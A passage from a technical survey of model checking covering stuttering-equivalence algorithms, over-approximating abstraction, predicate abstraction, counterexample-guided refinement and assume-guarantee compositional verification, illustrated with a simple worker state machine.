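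Browne and colleagues show how to describe a finite system up to stuttering by a single CTL formula without X. They use the weak until f W g, which holds on a path if f U g holds or if f holds for ever. Their construction gives this condition for the busy state of the quotient:

busy → E[busy U done] ∧ E[busy U stopped] ∧ A[busy W (done ∨ stopped)] ∧ ¬EG busy.

The first two conjuncts list the classes that the state can reach next, the third excludes all others, and the last rules out divergence. Together with similar conditions for idle, done and stopped, the formula determines the worker up to divergence-sensitive stutter bisimulation. Any system, finite or infinite, is equivalent to the worker if it starts idle, gives each state exactly one of the four labels and meets the conditions in every reachable state.

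The conjunct ¬EG busy also shows how little the quotient contributes to a proof of P2. Leaving out the loop on busy requires knowing that the worker cannot stay busy forever, which is nearly all of P2. For the infinite worker, this follows from the count n, by the same argument that proved P2 directly. The quotient helps more with P4, because the backward search for EF stopped never halts on the worker but does halt on the quotient's four states.

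### Computing the quotient

In a finite system, an infinite path must repeat a state. A state can therefore diverge only if it can reach a cycle within its class, and an algorithm can search for such cycles. Browne and colleagues used this in the first polynomial algorithm, whose running time grows with the fifth power of the number of states. They conjectured that a much faster algorithm was possible.

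In 1990, Jan Friso Groote and Vaandrager gave an algorithm for stuttering equivalence that runs in time O(mn) for n states and m steps. It refines a partition as the algorithms for strong bisimulation do, but it splits a block B against a block C according to whether a state can reach C by a path that stays in B until its last step. To avoid searching for these paths each time, it first merges the states on every cycle of equally labelled states. Every path inside B then leads to a bottom state, one with no step to another state of B. If every bottom state has a step into C, every state of B can reach C through B, and no split is needed. In a worker with jobs of length up to one million, the only bottom state of the busy block is busy(1). It has steps to both done and stopped, so the block stays whole, whereas strong bisimulation produced a million blocks.

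Ranzato and Tapparo call the equivalence that this algorithm computes divergence-blind. The standard way to make it divergence-sensitive is to add a new state with its own label and a self-loop before merging the cycles of equally labelled states, and to give every state on such a cycle a transition to the new state. The ability to diverge then appears as the ability to reach the new label.

For a quarter of a century nobody knew whether O(mn) could be improved. Groote and Wijs (2016), in *An O(m log n) Algorithm for Stuttering Equivalence and Branching Bisimulation*, lowered the running time to O(m log n), the bound Paige and Tarjan had reached for strong bisimulation. When a block splits, their algorithm searches for the states of both halves in parallel and stops as soon as it has found the smaller half. In their tests it was orders of magnitude faster than existing algorithms, especially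 on large systems. *Stuttering equivalence is too slow!* (2016) then showed that the published algorithm did not meet its bound, and corrected the faults so that it does. To compute branching bisimulation, the algorithm first had to turn actions into state labels, which added a term to the running time that depends on the number of actions. Jansen, Groote and colleagues removed this conversion with a simpler algorithm, in *A simpler O(m log n) algorithm for branching bisimilarity on labelled transition systems* (2019).

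The stuttering quotient is quick to compute and often much smaller than the original system, so people also compute it before they test for an equivalence that is harder to check, such as one based on traces. The algorithms that compute it need a finite system as input. For infinite systems, researchers have tried learning the relation, as in *Branching Bisimulation Learning* (2025).

### Requirements that count steps

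Any requirement that counts steps is lost in the quotient. Suppose an operator wants every job to end within three steps. With e short for done ∨ stopped, the requirement is

AG(busy → AX(e ∨ AX(e ∨ AX e))).

The worker violates the deadline, because a job of length 4 can still be busy after three steps. The quotient satisfies it, because every job there ends after one step. Anyone who checked only the quotient would approve a deadline that the worker misses. The same can happen with any response deadline stated in steps, including one for shutting down an AI system.

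*The stuttering principle revisited* (Kučera and Strejček, 2005) extended the invariance theorem to LTL formulas with a given nesting depth of X. A formula with at most n nested X operators cannot distinguish a block of n + 1 equal labels from a longer finite block. A worker whose jobs have length at most n + 1 therefore satisfies the same LTL formulas of this depth as the full worker. The three-step deadline can be written in LTL with three nested X operators, so a model with jobs of length up to 4 is enough to check it. This model has seven states and violates the deadline, as the full worker does. A deadline of a thousand steps needs jobs of length up to 1,001.

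A count of steps is often a poor substitute for time. Browne and colleagues warn that in a system of several processes, X refers to the next state of the whole system, which need not be the next state of the process of interest. If a requirement is stated in seconds, the model needs a clock whose reading appears in the labels. Each tick then changes a label, so it is no longer a stuttering step, and the quotient must distinguish as many clock readings as the deadline requires.

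## Over-approximating abstraction and universal properties, 1992–2003

Leaving the loop on busy out of the worker's four-state quotient requires knowing that every job ends. Existential abstraction needs no such knowledge. It includes the loop because some busy state has a step to another busy state, which gives the model a run that the worker does not have. In *Model Checking and Abstraction*, Clarke, Grumberg and Long (1994) built a verification method on this rule, which they had first presented in 1992. They accepted the extra runs because a compiler can produce the model directly from the program text, and because every universal formula true of the model is also true of the program.

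### Building the model

A program has variables v₁, …, vₙ, and a state gives each of them a value. For each variable the engineer chooses a smaller set of abstract values and a surjection hᵢ onto it, that is, a map that reaches every abstract value. Together these maps form a surjection h from concrete states to abstract states. The minimal abstract transition system then has

- an initial state a whenever h(s) = a for some initial state s of the program,
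- a step a → b whenever s → t for some states s and t with h(s) = a and h(t) = b.

Any system over the same abstract states that includes all the initial states and steps of the minimal system simulates the program through the pairs (s, h(s)). Among these systems, the minimal one has the fewest extra runs.

For the worker, h keeps the label and forgets n. The model A is the four-state quotient with the loop added on busy.

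The definition alone does not give a practical method, because it refers to all the steps of the original program, which may be too many to represent. Clarke and colleagues therefore start from the program text and write each kind of step as a logical formula over the old and new values of the variables. For instance, the worker's countdown is n ≥ 2 ∧ n′ = n − 1, where n′ is the value after the step. Abstracting the whole formula at once would give the minimal system, but their compiler instead abstracts each basic relation, such as n ≥ 2, separately and joins the results with the same connectives.

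This loses no information at "or" and "there exists", but it can lose some at "and" and "for all". Suppose an abstraction of the worker merges the lengths 1 and 2 into one value, low, and the program ignores a stop request if n ≠ 1 ∧ n ≠ 2. Neither length passes this test, but 2 satisfies n ≠ 1 and 1 satisfies n ≠ 2, so the compiled model allows a low job to ignore the request. The compiled model can therefore have more steps than the minimal system. It still simulates the program because it keeps every step of the minimal system, since a pair of concrete values that satisfies a conjunction also satisfies each half.

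### The preservation theorem

**Theorem.** If M ⪯ A and f is an ACTL* formula with A ⊨ f, then M ⊨ f.

Let H be the simulation. If (s, a) is in H, then by path lifting every path π of M from s has a corresponding path π̂ of A from a, and H pairs the states of the two paths position by position. For an abstraction map h, π̂ is h applied to each state of π. With f in negation normal form, induction on f shows that if (s, a) is in H and a satisfies a state formula, then so does s, and that if π̂ satisfies a path formula, then so does π.

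- For a label or a negated label, s and a agree because L(s) = L(a).
- For A f, suppose a satisfies A f, and take any path π from s. Its lift π̂ starts at a, so f holds on π̂, and by the induction hypothesis on π. Since π was arbitrary, s satisfies A f.
- The cases of ∧, ∨, X and U, and of a state formula read as a path formula, go as in the proof for bisimulation, but only from A to M. The case of f R g is like that of f U g.

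Finally, let s be an initial state of M. H pairs it with some initial state a of A. Since A ⊨ f, the state a satisfies f, and so does s.

LTL lies inside ACTL*, so the theorem covers every linear-time formula. It does not require M to be finite.

The proof needs equal labels only in the first case, where formulas can negate labels, so neither state may have a label that the other lacks. If the worker's map merged done into idle and kept only the label idle, AG ¬done would be true of the model and false of the worker. Clarke and colleagues avoid this by letting formulas mention only abstract values. A basic formula "v has abstract value d" then means, for the program, that v has one of the concrete values that h sends to d. The proof needs the pairing of initial states only in the last step. Without it, if the worker could also start in stopped, a check that begins at idle could miss runs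 that begin at stopped.

The proof also requires every state of M to have a successor, so that every run is an infinite path, which A quantifies over and which has an infinite lift. In *Skeleton Abstraction for Universal Temporal Properties*, Wallner and Wolf (2022) show how preservation can fail otherwise, using a Petri net, a model in which transitions move tokens between places. A place p holds three tokens that are not all of one colour, and the only transition needs three tokens of the same colour, so the net is stuck. The abstraction ignores colours, so its transition can fire and empty p. As a result, "p eventually holds at most one token" is true of the abstraction and false of the net. The usual repair adds a step from each stuck state to itself, but the abstraction has no matching step, so it no longer simulates the net and the theorem no longer applies.

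The induction fails for E f. If a satisfies E f, then f holds on some path π̂ from a. To conclude anything about s, we need a corresponding path from s, but a simulation only lifts paths from M to A. In the model, EX stopped holds at busy because of the path busy, stopped, stopped, … The worker has no corresponding path from busy(3), since its only step from there leads to busy(2).

### What the model proves about the worker

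P1, AG(stopped → AG ¬done), is universal and true of A, so by the theorem it also holds for the infinite-state worker. The algorithm visits only four states to check it.

The check on A gives the wrong answer for P3, AG(busy → EX stopped), because of busy(3). P4, AG EF stopped, is true of both A and the worker, but the theorem does not guarantee that it carries over from A to the worker. Deleting steps from the concrete system leaves fewer steps for A to match, so A also simulates the reduced worker, which violates P4 because it lacks the two steps into stopped. Inferring P4 from the check on A would therefore give the wrong answer for the reduced worker.

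Clarke and colleagues note that the absence of deadlock raises the same problem, because it is a claim that some further step exists. They recommend proving a stronger, universal progress property instead. In a footnote, one of the three adds that people really want the stronger property, since a system that will do something useful is better than one that only might do so.

Even a universal formula can fail on A and still hold for the worker, as P2 does.

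A property can also hold vacuously, meaning that part of the formula is irrelevant to its being true. The check on A proves P1 even for the worker without stops, which satisfies P1 because it never reaches stopped. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010) study this problem in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*. They quote researchers at IBM's Haifa laboratory, who found that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that every such pass pointed to a real problem. Over-approximation does not help to detect these passes, because showing that the worker can reach stopped requires proving an existential formula, EF stopped.

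### Exact abstractions

Clarke and colleagues also give a condition under which the model preserves all of CTL*. The equivalence relations that define the merged classes must be congruences for the program's basic relations, meaning that replacing a relation's arguments by equivalent ones never changes whether it holds. In that case, abstracting the relations one by one gives the minimal system, and whenever the model has a step a → b, every member of a has a step to every member of b. If a is initial, so are all its members.

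The pairs (s, h(s)) therefore form a bisimulation. The only new step is matching the model's transitions in the program. If h(s) → b, then b = h(t) for some t because h is surjective, and s → t by exactness. So every CTL* formula, including P3 and P4, has the same truth value in both systems.

The condition is stronger than bisimulation requires. In the earlier example of the worker that stores each customer's name, merging states that differ only in the name gives a bisimilar model. But the program contains the relation name′ = name, which becomes false if only one of the two names is changed. The equivalence that merges all names is therefore not a congruence, and the abstraction is not exact in this sense, although it preserves every CTL* formula. It would be exact if the worker read a new, arbitrary name at every step.

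In the experience of Clarke and colleagues, requiring exactness generally allows very little simplification. They give the result without proofs and do not use it in their examples.

### Galois connections

In 1995 Claire Loiseaux, Susanne Graf, Joseph Sifakis, Ahmed Bouajjani and Saddek Bensalem described abstraction in terms of sets of states instead of single states. They used a tool that Patrick and Radhia Cousot had brought into program analysis in the 1970s. Let α translate each set X of concrete states into a set of abstract states, and let γ translate each set Y of abstract states into a set of concrete states. The pair (α, γ) is a Galois connection when, for all X and Y,

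α(X) ⊆ Y exactly when X ⊆ γ(Y).

For an abstraction map h, α(X) is the set of abstract states h(s) with s in X, and γ(Y) is the set of concrete states that h maps into Y. In the worker example, α({busy(7)}) = {busy}, and γ({busy}) contains every busy(n). Applying α and then γ to a set of concrete states can therefore add states but never remove any. α(X) is also the smallest, and hence the most precise, abstract description that covers X.

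Write pre(X) for the set of states of M that have a step into X, and pre_A(Y) for the same operation on the abstract model. M and A are in the right relation when, for every set Y of abstract states,

α(pre(γ(Y))) ⊆ pre_A(Y).

For Y = {stopped}, γ(Y) contains only the worker's state stopped. The worker can step into that state from busy(1), busy(2) and stopped, which α maps to {busy, stopped}. These are exactly the states from which A can step to stopped, so the inclusion holds. For an abstraction map, requiring the inclusion for every Y amounts to the step-matching clause of simulation.

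The condition gives a proof of preservation that doesn't use paths. Suppose every successor of h(s) in A lies in Y, so AX Y holds at h(s). If s had a successor t outside γ(Y), then h(t) would lie in the complement of Y. The inclusion, applied to that complement, would give h(s) a successor outside Y, contradicting the assumption. So all successors of s lie in γ(Y). AG and AF are limits of repeated AX, and the argument carries over to these limits. Loiseaux and her colleagues worked with the μ-calculus, a logic built from one-step operators and such limits that can express all of CTL*. They showed that its universal formulas transfer from the abstract system to the concrete one, and its existential formulas transfer in the opposite direction.

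Translating in the opposite direction shows that P3 fails as a set. The states of A that can stop at the next step are busy and stopped. γ maps busy to every busy(n), but only two of those can stop at the next step.

The Cousots' framework was used mainly in compilers, where an expert designs one fixed abstraction by hand. Clarke and colleagues point out that verification engineers constantly need new abstractions, because each must keep enough detail for the proof but little enough to fit in memory. A tool therefore has to generate the abstract operations automatically.

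### The experiments of 1994

Clarke and colleagues built such a tool and tried it on hardware designs. One was a circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers by repeated shifting and adding. Their model checker stored sets of states as binary decision diagrams, which are compact graphs for logical formulas, but the diagrams for multiplication grow exponentially with the number of bits, so a direct check was hopeless. They replaced the second factor and the output by their remainders modulo a number m. They left the first factor alone because its bits determine when the circuit adds. For all remainders i and j they then checked the formula

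AG(waiting ∧ req ∧ in₁ mod m = i ∧ in₂ mod m = j → A(¬ack U (ack ∧ (overflow ∨ output mod m = ij mod m)))).

In words, after every request the circuit eventually acknowledges, and at that moment either it reports an overflow or the output has the right remainder modulo m. They checked this for m = 5, 7, 9, 11 and 32. No two of these numbers share a factor, and their product is 110,880, more than the 65,536 possible outputs, so by the Chinese remainder theorem the five remainders determine the output.

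A circuit that always reported an overflow would also pass. To rule it out, they used a different abstraction, which keeps only the number of binary digits of each value. The product fits if the digit counts of the factors add up to at most 16, and does not fit if they add up to 18 or more. If the sum is 17, the product may or may not fit, so they wrote requirements only for the other cases.

| Design | What the abstraction keeps | Processor time |
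|---|---|---|
| 16-bit multiplier, result | remainders modulo 5, 7, 9, 11 and 32 | just under 30 minutes |
| 16-bit multiplier, overflow signal | number of binary digits | under a minute |
| parity of a 16-bit number | lowest bit and parity | a few seconds |
| sorting array for eight 16-bit numbers | whether a value is below c | just under 5 minutes |
| pipelined arithmetic unit, 64 registers of 64 bits | three addresses, three values | just under 6½ hours |

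For the sorting array, the tool treats c as an extra variable that never changes, so one run covers all values of c. Clarke and colleagues called this a symbolic abstraction. They checked that for every c, the numbers below c are eventually on the correct side of the rest and stay there, which implies that the array ends up sorted. They used a second formula to check that no numbers are lost or added during sorting.

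The arithmetic unit reads two registers, computes, and writes the result to a third, and it starts new instructions before earlier ones have finished. Its verification combines two symbolic abstractions. The address abstraction keeps three symbolic registers, ra, rb and rc, and groups all others together. The content abstraction distinguishes the symbolic values ca, cb and ca + cb from everything else. The formula for addition requires the value in rc three cycles after the instruction to equal the sum of the values in ra and rb after two cycles. Because the names are symbolic, one check covers all registers and all values.

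The circuit has over 4,000 bits of state and more than 10¹³⁰⁰ reachable states. The largest such unit that anyone had verified without abstraction had 8 registers of 32 bits, and verifying it took about 4½ hours. Verification time grew with the cube of the number of registers and the square of their width, so 64 registers of 64 bits would take about a year. With the abstraction, the time grew only linearly in both.

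### Predicate abstraction

Each of these abstractions came from an insight into the design and required finite data. In 1997 Graf and Saidi's *Construction of Abstract State Graphs with PVS* removed the restriction to finite data by using a theorem prover for the arithmetic. The user supplies predicates φ₁, …, φₖ on the program's variables, and an abstract state records whether each predicate is true, false or unknown.

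To find the abstract successors of a state under a program step, the tool uses the prover to check, for each predicate φᵢ, whether φᵢ holds after the step from every concrete state the abstract state represents, and whether ¬φᵢ does. If the prover can establish neither, φᵢ becomes unknown, and the tool explores both possibilities. For the worker's countdown step and the single predicate n ≤ 2, a few of these checks cover all job lengths. From n ≤ 2, the prover shows that n ≤ 2 and n ≥ 2 together imply n − 1 ≤ 2, so the predicate stays true. From n > 2, it can prove neither n − 1 ≤ 2 (false for n = 5) nor n − 1 > 2 (false for n = 3), so the model gets a step to each value of the predicate.

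The prover may fail to prove a true implication, since arithmetic in general is undecidable. The predicate then becomes unknown, and the model gains steps but never loses any, so universal formulas still transfer from the model to the program. The number of proofs limits how many predicates are practical, because k predicates have up to 2ᵏ combinations. Graf and Saidi considered a few thousand successor computations the practical limit. They advise taking the predicates from the conditions that guard the program's steps and splitting compound conditions into their parts.

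Their small example is the alternating-bit protocol, in which a sender attaches a bit to each message and repeats the message until the receiver confirms that bit. The requirement is that the list of received messages equals the list of sent ones, or lacks only the latest. Using only the predicates from the guards, the tool submitted 34 implications to the prover and in 68 seconds built a model with 5 states, which was too coarse to prove the requirement. After the user added one more predicate, that the message in transit is the last one sent, every state of the new model satisfied the requirement.

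Graf and Saidi then verified a Philips retransmission protocol. Others had proved it correct with theorem provers after supplying strong auxiliary invariants by hand, but Graf and Saidi's tool did not need these invariants. The version in Verimag's *Verification of a Bounded Retransmission Protocol by automatic abstraction* allows packages of any size and any positive limit on the number of retries, so a finite-state search of the protocol itself could not have covered every case.

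### Refinement from spurious counterexamples

When the model for the alternating-bit protocol was too coarse, a person had to find the missing predicate. In 2000 Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues automated this step in *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement*. Their program uses the counterexample from the failed check to choose which merged state to split. Robert Kurshan's localization reduction had already used counterexamples, but it either kept a variable whole or dropped it, while the new method can keep part of the information about a variable.

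A variant of the worker shows the procedure. It takes only jobs of length 4 to one million, and has 1,000,003 states. The requirement is that no stop takes effect within three steps of idle:

AG(idle → AX AX AX ¬stopped).

This is true because even the shortest job passes through busy(4), busy(3) and busy(2) first. The starting model has four states, one for each label.

1. **Check the model.** The formula fails, with the counterexample idle, busy, stopped, stopped.
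2. **Replay the counterexample on the system.** Begin with the concrete initial states that match the first abstract state, which gives {idle}. Compute their successors and keep those that match the second, which gives busy(4) up to busy(1,000,000). None of these has a step to stopped, so the next set is empty and the counterexample is spurious. If no set had been empty, the system would really violate the formula, and the search would be over.
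3. **Sort the members of the last state that could be reached, here busy.** The replay reached busy(4) and above. The step to stopped in the model comes from busy(1) and busy(2), which the replay did not reach. For busy(3) neither is the case.
4. **Split the state** so that no part contains both a state that the replay reached and a source of the spurious step. Here busy becomes {1, 2, 3} and {4, …, 1,000,000}.
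5. **Return to step 1** with the refined model.

The refined model still fails, with the counterexample idle, {4, …}, {1, 2, 3}, stopped. Replaying it on the system reaches busy(4) and above, then only busy(3), and then no matching state, so busy(3) has to be separated from busy(1) and busy(2). In the third model, a run from idle is always in one of the busy classes after three steps, so the formula holds, and by the preservation theorem it also holds of the system. The final model has six states and keeps all jobs of length 4 or more together because the proof doesn't depend on their exact lengths.

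Clarke and colleagues prove that finding the smallest refinement that removes a counterexample is NP-hard in general, which means that no one knows an efficient algorithm for it. The difficulty comes from states like busy(3), which can be placed on either side. If there are no such states, their algorithm finds the smallest refinement in polynomial time. Otherwise, it puts them with the sources of the spurious step, as above, and the resulting refinement may be larger than necessary.

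Some counterexamples are loops, such as "busy for ever". The concrete loops behind one abstract loop can have different lengths and start at different points, so unwinding the abstract loop until the pattern repeats can take exponentially many rounds. A much shorter unwinding is enough, because a concrete path that goes round the loop more times than one of its abstract states has members must visit some member twice, and the path between those two visits is itself a concrete loop. The number of rounds needed therefore depends on the size of the smallest abstract state on the loop.

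On a finite system the procedure always ends, because each round splits a merged state and a state with one member cannot be split. For ACTL* formulas whose violations show up as a path or a loop, it ends with either a proof or a real violation. Some ACTL* formulas have violations of another form. For example, in U, the worker that takes only jobs of length 1, the formula AX done ∨ AX stopped is false at busy, and showing this takes two branches. On an infinite system the procedure may never end.

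The initial model also comes from the program text. Two combinations of values share an abstract state if every basic condition in the program has the same truth value for both. For variables x and y with values 0, 1 and 2 and the conditions x = y, x < y and y = 2, the nine pairs fall into five classes. Abstracting x and y separately could not produce these classes, since whether x < y depends on both.

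Clarke and colleagues compared their program on five benchmark designs with the model checker NuSMV, to which they had added a standard reduction that removes irrelevant variables. Their program was faster on all five, and on the largest, a model of a PCI bus, it took less than a quarter of the time. They also claim that it needs an order of magnitude less memory while checking the formulas. Their table supports this for only one design, where the saving was a factor of 39; for the other four, it ranged from almost nothing to a factor of about three.

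*Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking*, by Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, gave the full theory of the refinement method in 2003. Their main test was a Fujitsu multimedia processor with about 500 registers after simplification. Neither NuSMV with the added reduction nor another state-of-the-art model checker could handle it. The new program abstracted 144 variables, refined the model three times and found a subtle, previously unnoticed error. The concrete system was itself an abstraction, since Fujitsu's engineers had reduced the original 61,500 lines of hardware description to about 10,600 by hand. The program's replay could confirm the error only against this shorter version. Whether a property proved of the shorter version also holds of the chip depends on how the engineers made their cuts, and no theorem in the method covers that step.

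## Checking components separately with simulation, 1981–2026

Fujitsu's engineers simplified their processor as a whole. Many systems are large because they consist of parts that run in parallel, and one can also check those parts one at a time. A worker that takes jobs of length at most 4 has seven states, so ten such workers in parallel have 7¹⁰ states, about 282 million. Replacing each worker with the four-state model still leaves about a million states, and a hundred four-state models have more than 10⁶⁰. This growth is called the state explosion problem.

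Clarke, Long and McMillan warned in 1989 that properties that hold for a component alone often fail once it joins the others, and proposed checking each component together with a simple "interface process" that stands for its surroundings. The idea of reasoning about a component from its surroundings is older. In 1981 Jayadev Misra and Mani Chandy published a method for proving properties of a network of processes from the specifications of its members. Amir Pnueli gave the idea its usual form in 1985 with the triple ⟨p⟩ M ⟨q⟩, which means that whenever M is part of a system that satisfies the assumption p, the system also satisfies the guarantee q. If ⟨p⟩ M ⟨q⟩ holds and another component N satisfies p without any assumption, then M and N together satisfy q. This style of proof is called assume-guarantee reasoning.

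### Simulation under parallel composition

Grumberg and Long, in *Model Checking and Modular Verification* (1994), used simulation to check components separately. The states of their parallel composition M ∥ N are the pairs (m, n) in which m and n agree on every label that M and N share. The composition has a step (m, n) → (m′, n′) when m → m′ and n → n′, so the components move in lockstep. A pair is initial if both its members are, and it carries the labels of both. A can now simulate M even if A has fewer labels, because states related by the simulation need to agree only on the labels of A.

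Two facts connect simulation with composition.

- **Simulation is a preorder,** as Milner had noted: M ⪯ M, and M ⪯ A ⪯ B gives M ⪯ B.
- **Composition preserves it.** If M ⪯ A, then M ∥ N ⪯ A ∥ N.

Simulation is a preorder because pairing each state with itself gives a simulation, and two simulations can be chained through the states of A. To prove the second fact, let H be a simulation from M to A, and let (m, n) be paired with (a, n) whenever (m, a) is in H. If (m, n) steps to (m′, n′), then a can step to some a′ that H pairs with m′. The pair (a′, n′) is a state of A ∥ N because a′ agrees with m′ on all labels of A, and m′ agrees with n′ on all labels that M and N share.

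Together with the preservation theorem, this gives the method's basic rule that if M ⪯ A and A ∥ N satisfies an ACTL formula f, then M ∥ N satisfies f.

Suppose the worker has a warning lamp N, which lights one step after the worker stops and then stays lit. The lamp has four states, which record whether the worker has stopped and whether the lamp is lit. Composing it with the worker's four-state abstract model gives a system with five reachable states. All five satisfy AG(lit → AG ¬done), which means that once the lamp is lit, no job is ever finished. By the rule, the formula also holds for the lamp composed with the infinite worker. It could not have been checked on either component alone, since the lamp has no label done and the worker has no label lit.

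Pairing (m, n) with m also shows that M ∥ N ⪯ M, so a universal formula that is true of M is true of every system that contains M. Formulas that use the existential quantifier E have no such guarantee. For example, if the worker runs beside an operator who never asks for a stop, modelled as a single state without the label stopped, it loses its steps into stopped and violates P4, AG EF stopped, as the reduced worker did earlier. Grumberg and Long leave E out of their logic so that one check of a component covers all its environments, and their example of an excluded formula has the same form as P4.

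Composition can also block a system. When the worker is composed with a component that is never busy, it cannot leave idle, so the composite has no infinite path and every formula that begins with A is vacuously true of it. Grumberg and Long avoid this for circuits by starting from Moore machines, which have separate inputs and outputs and must accept every combination of inputs in every state.

Grumberg and Long's systems may carry fairness conditions, which restrict the paths that count, so simulation has to match whole fair paths instead of single steps. This relation is transitive, unlike Park's version for fair automata, but Grumberg and Long left open how to compute it efficiently in general. They gave polynomial algorithms for special cases, such as when the abstract model has no fairness conditions or is deterministic.

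### The maximal model of a formula

Engineers often write an assumption as a formula, while the rule above needs a component. Grumberg and Long convert one into the other. For every ACTL formula f they construct a system T(f), called its tableau or maximal model, such that

M ⊨ f exactly when M ⪯ T(f).

A state of T(f) consists of a set of labels and a set of formulas of the form AX g, where g comes from f. There is a transition from s to t if t satisfies g for every AX g in s, and the initial states are those that satisfy f. A fairness condition excludes paths that postpone the second operand of an "until" forever.

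For P1, AG(stopped → AG ¬done), the only promise that varies between the relevant states is AX AG ¬done, "from the next step on, never done". Leaving out states without successors, five states remain:

| Labels | Promises "never done from the next step on"? | Can step to |
|---|---|---|
| none | no | all five states |
| done | no | all five states |
| none | yes | the two promising states without done |
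| done | yes | the two promising states without done |
| stopped | yes | the two promising states without done |

A stopped state without the promise would violate P1, so the model has none. To show that this model simulates any system satisfying P1, we pair each state of the system with the model state that has the same labels and has the promise exactly when the promise is true in the system's state. The worker's idle and busy states are paired with the first row, done with the second and stopped with the last. Conversely, T(f) satisfies f, so by the preservation theorem every system that T(f) simulates also satisfies f.

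T(P1) can now replace the worker alongside the lamp. When the lamp is lit, the worker has already stopped, so T(P1) is in a promising state without done and can never show done again. The lamp's property therefore holds with any worker that satisfies P1.

Grumberg and Long proved the theorem for ACTL. *An automata-theoretic approach to modular model checking* extended maximal models to all of ACTL*.

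Grumberg and Long tried their method on the controller of a small stack-based processor. One unit of the controller interprets instructions, and the other makes all the memory references and signals to the first when an operation can go ahead. Several requirements held for the memory unit alone, and so for any processor containing it. A requirement about what happens after a pop from the stack failed. In the counterexample, a push and a pop were requested at the same time, which the designers had assumed never happens. Grumberg and Long wrote this assumption as AG(¬push ∨ ¬pop) and composed its maximal model with the memory unit and a simple model of the memory, and the requirement held. They then showed that the instruction unit satisfies the assumption.

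### Circular assumptions

In this example, the instruction unit met its obligation on its own. Often, though, each component behaves well only if the other does. For safety properties, the circular rule allows a proof to use both assumptions at once.

Let P and Q be non-empty safety properties over labels that M and N share. Say that P holds up to k on a run if some sequence in P begins with the same k label sets. The rule has two premises:

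1. on every run of M, for every k, if Q holds up to k, then P holds up to k + 1;
2. on every run of N, for every k, if P holds up to k, then Q holds up to k + 1.

The conclusion is that every run of M ∥ N satisfies both P and Q.

The proof is by induction on k. Both properties hold up to 0 because they are non-empty. Suppose both hold up to k on some run of M ∥ N. That run is also a run of M and of N, so by the premises both hold up to k + 1. Both therefore hold up to every k, and the run satisfies them because they are safety properties.

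Without the extra step in the premises, the conclusion could be false. Suppose M copies y into x and N copies x into y, both within the same step. Let P be "x is always 0" and Q be "y is always 0". Each component keeps its variable at 0 as long as the other does, but x and y can both be 1 from the start.

The circular argument fails for liveness properties even with a delay. Let M be a service that waits for "N ready" and then reports "M ready", and let N be a service that waits for "M ready" and then reports "N ready". Let P be F(M ready) and Q be F(N ready). M satisfies "if N is eventually ready, so is M", and N satisfies the reverse. When they run together, both wait forever, so neither P nor Q holds. The induction is still valid, but it shows only that no finite part of the run rules out P, which is true of every run when P is a liveness property.

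*Decomposing Specifications of Concurrent Systems* applies circular reasoning to two processes that update numbers a and b. The proof that a detailed version of the first process implements its specification assumes only that b does not change while a > b. The proof for the second process assumes only that a does not change while b > a. The argument also requires that the two specifications together guarantee both facts. Each proof uses one simple fact about the other process instead of its full detailed description.

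Liveness proofs need an order in which the components discharge their obligations. Grumberg and Long verified in this way that their processor always eventually fetches another instruction:

1. The instruction unit, without assumptions, never makes two requests at once and never withdraws a request before it completes.
2. Given this, the memory unit with the memory model eventually completes every push and pop, and always eventually either has an instruction ready or sees a branch.
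3. Given that, the instruction unit always eventually fetches.

The instruction unit occurs twice, but step 1 depends on nothing later. In terms of simulation, suppose M ⪯ A, A ∥ N ⪯ B and M ∥ B ⊨ f. Then

M ∥ N ⪯ M ∥ M ∥ N ⪯ M ∥ A ∥ N ⪯ M ∥ B,

so M ∥ N satisfies f. The chain begins with the fact that M ⪯ M ∥ M, since M can run in step with a copy of itself. The result about the processor holds only if the real memory has a simulation into the memory model, which Grumberg and Long did not check.

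Misra, Chandy and Smith (1982), in *Proving safety and liveness of communicating processes with examples*, had made the same distinction for networks that exchange messages. They prove safety by induction on the number of messages sent, and liveness with techniques like those used to prove that a sequential program terminates. The proof of P2 for the worker uses the count n in the same way.

### Learning the assumption

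The rules do not specify how to find the assumptions. In *You assume, we guarantee*, Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani (1998) report that on large verification problems, the method's success depended critically on constructing suitable abstract modules. Cobleigh, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu (2003), in *Learning Assumptions for Compositional Verification*, automated this step for safety properties. In their systems, components synchronise on shared actions and otherwise take steps independently. They use the non-circular rule that ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩ and ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩ together imply ⟨true⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨P⟩.

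The assumption A is an abstract model of M₂ that must include all of M₂'s behaviour on the shared actions but exclude any behaviour that would make M₁ violate P. The weakest assumption under which M₁ satisfies P, A_w, allows every sequence of shared actions that cannot lead M₁ into a violation. The method uses L*, Dana Angluin's algorithm for learning an unknown finite automaton from answers to two kinds of question: whether the automaton accepts a given sequence, and whether a conjectured automaton is correct. If a conjecture is wrong, L* must receive a sequence that the conjectured automaton classifies incorrectly.

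L* records the answers in a table, with beginnings of sequences as rows and endings as columns. Rows with the same entries become one state of the next conjecture. If the smallest correct automaton has n states, L* makes at most n − 1 wrong conjectures.

A model checker supplies the answers. For a single sequence, it determines whether M₁ can violate P while following that sequence. A conjecture Aᵢ goes through these checks:

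1. **Does M₁ satisfy P under Aᵢ?** If it does not, Aᵢ allows too much, and the counterexample goes back to L*.
2. **Does M₂ satisfy Aᵢ?** If it does, the rule proves P of the whole system and the search ends.
3. **If M₂ does not, can M₁ violate P on the offending sequence?** If it can, the whole system violates P. If it cannot, Aᵢ excludes harmless behaviour, and the sequence goes back to L*.

The loop terminates because L* would eventually conjecture A_w. By definition, A_w passes the check on M₁, and any sequence of M₂ that A_w excludes leads M₁ to a real violation. The loop often stops earlier, with a smaller assumption.

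Cobleigh and colleagues illustrate this with a channel in which one component receives inputs and passes them on, and the other produces outputs and acknowledges them. The property requires inputs and outputs to alternate. The first conjecture has one state and forbids outputs, but it lets the second component acknowledge data without producing an output, so a second input can arrive too early. The next conjecture has two states and, roughly, requires an output between a send and its acknowledgement. It passes both checks, which proves the property.

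They also analysed part of the control software of K9, an experimental Mars rover at NASA. The learning method's fourth conjecture, which had five states, led to a real violation of the property. The method's largest search covered 464 states and 2,500 transitions, while a direct check covered 3,630 states and 34,653 transitions. But the learning method took 8.639 seconds and the direct check took 0.535 seconds.

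### Does decomposition save effort?

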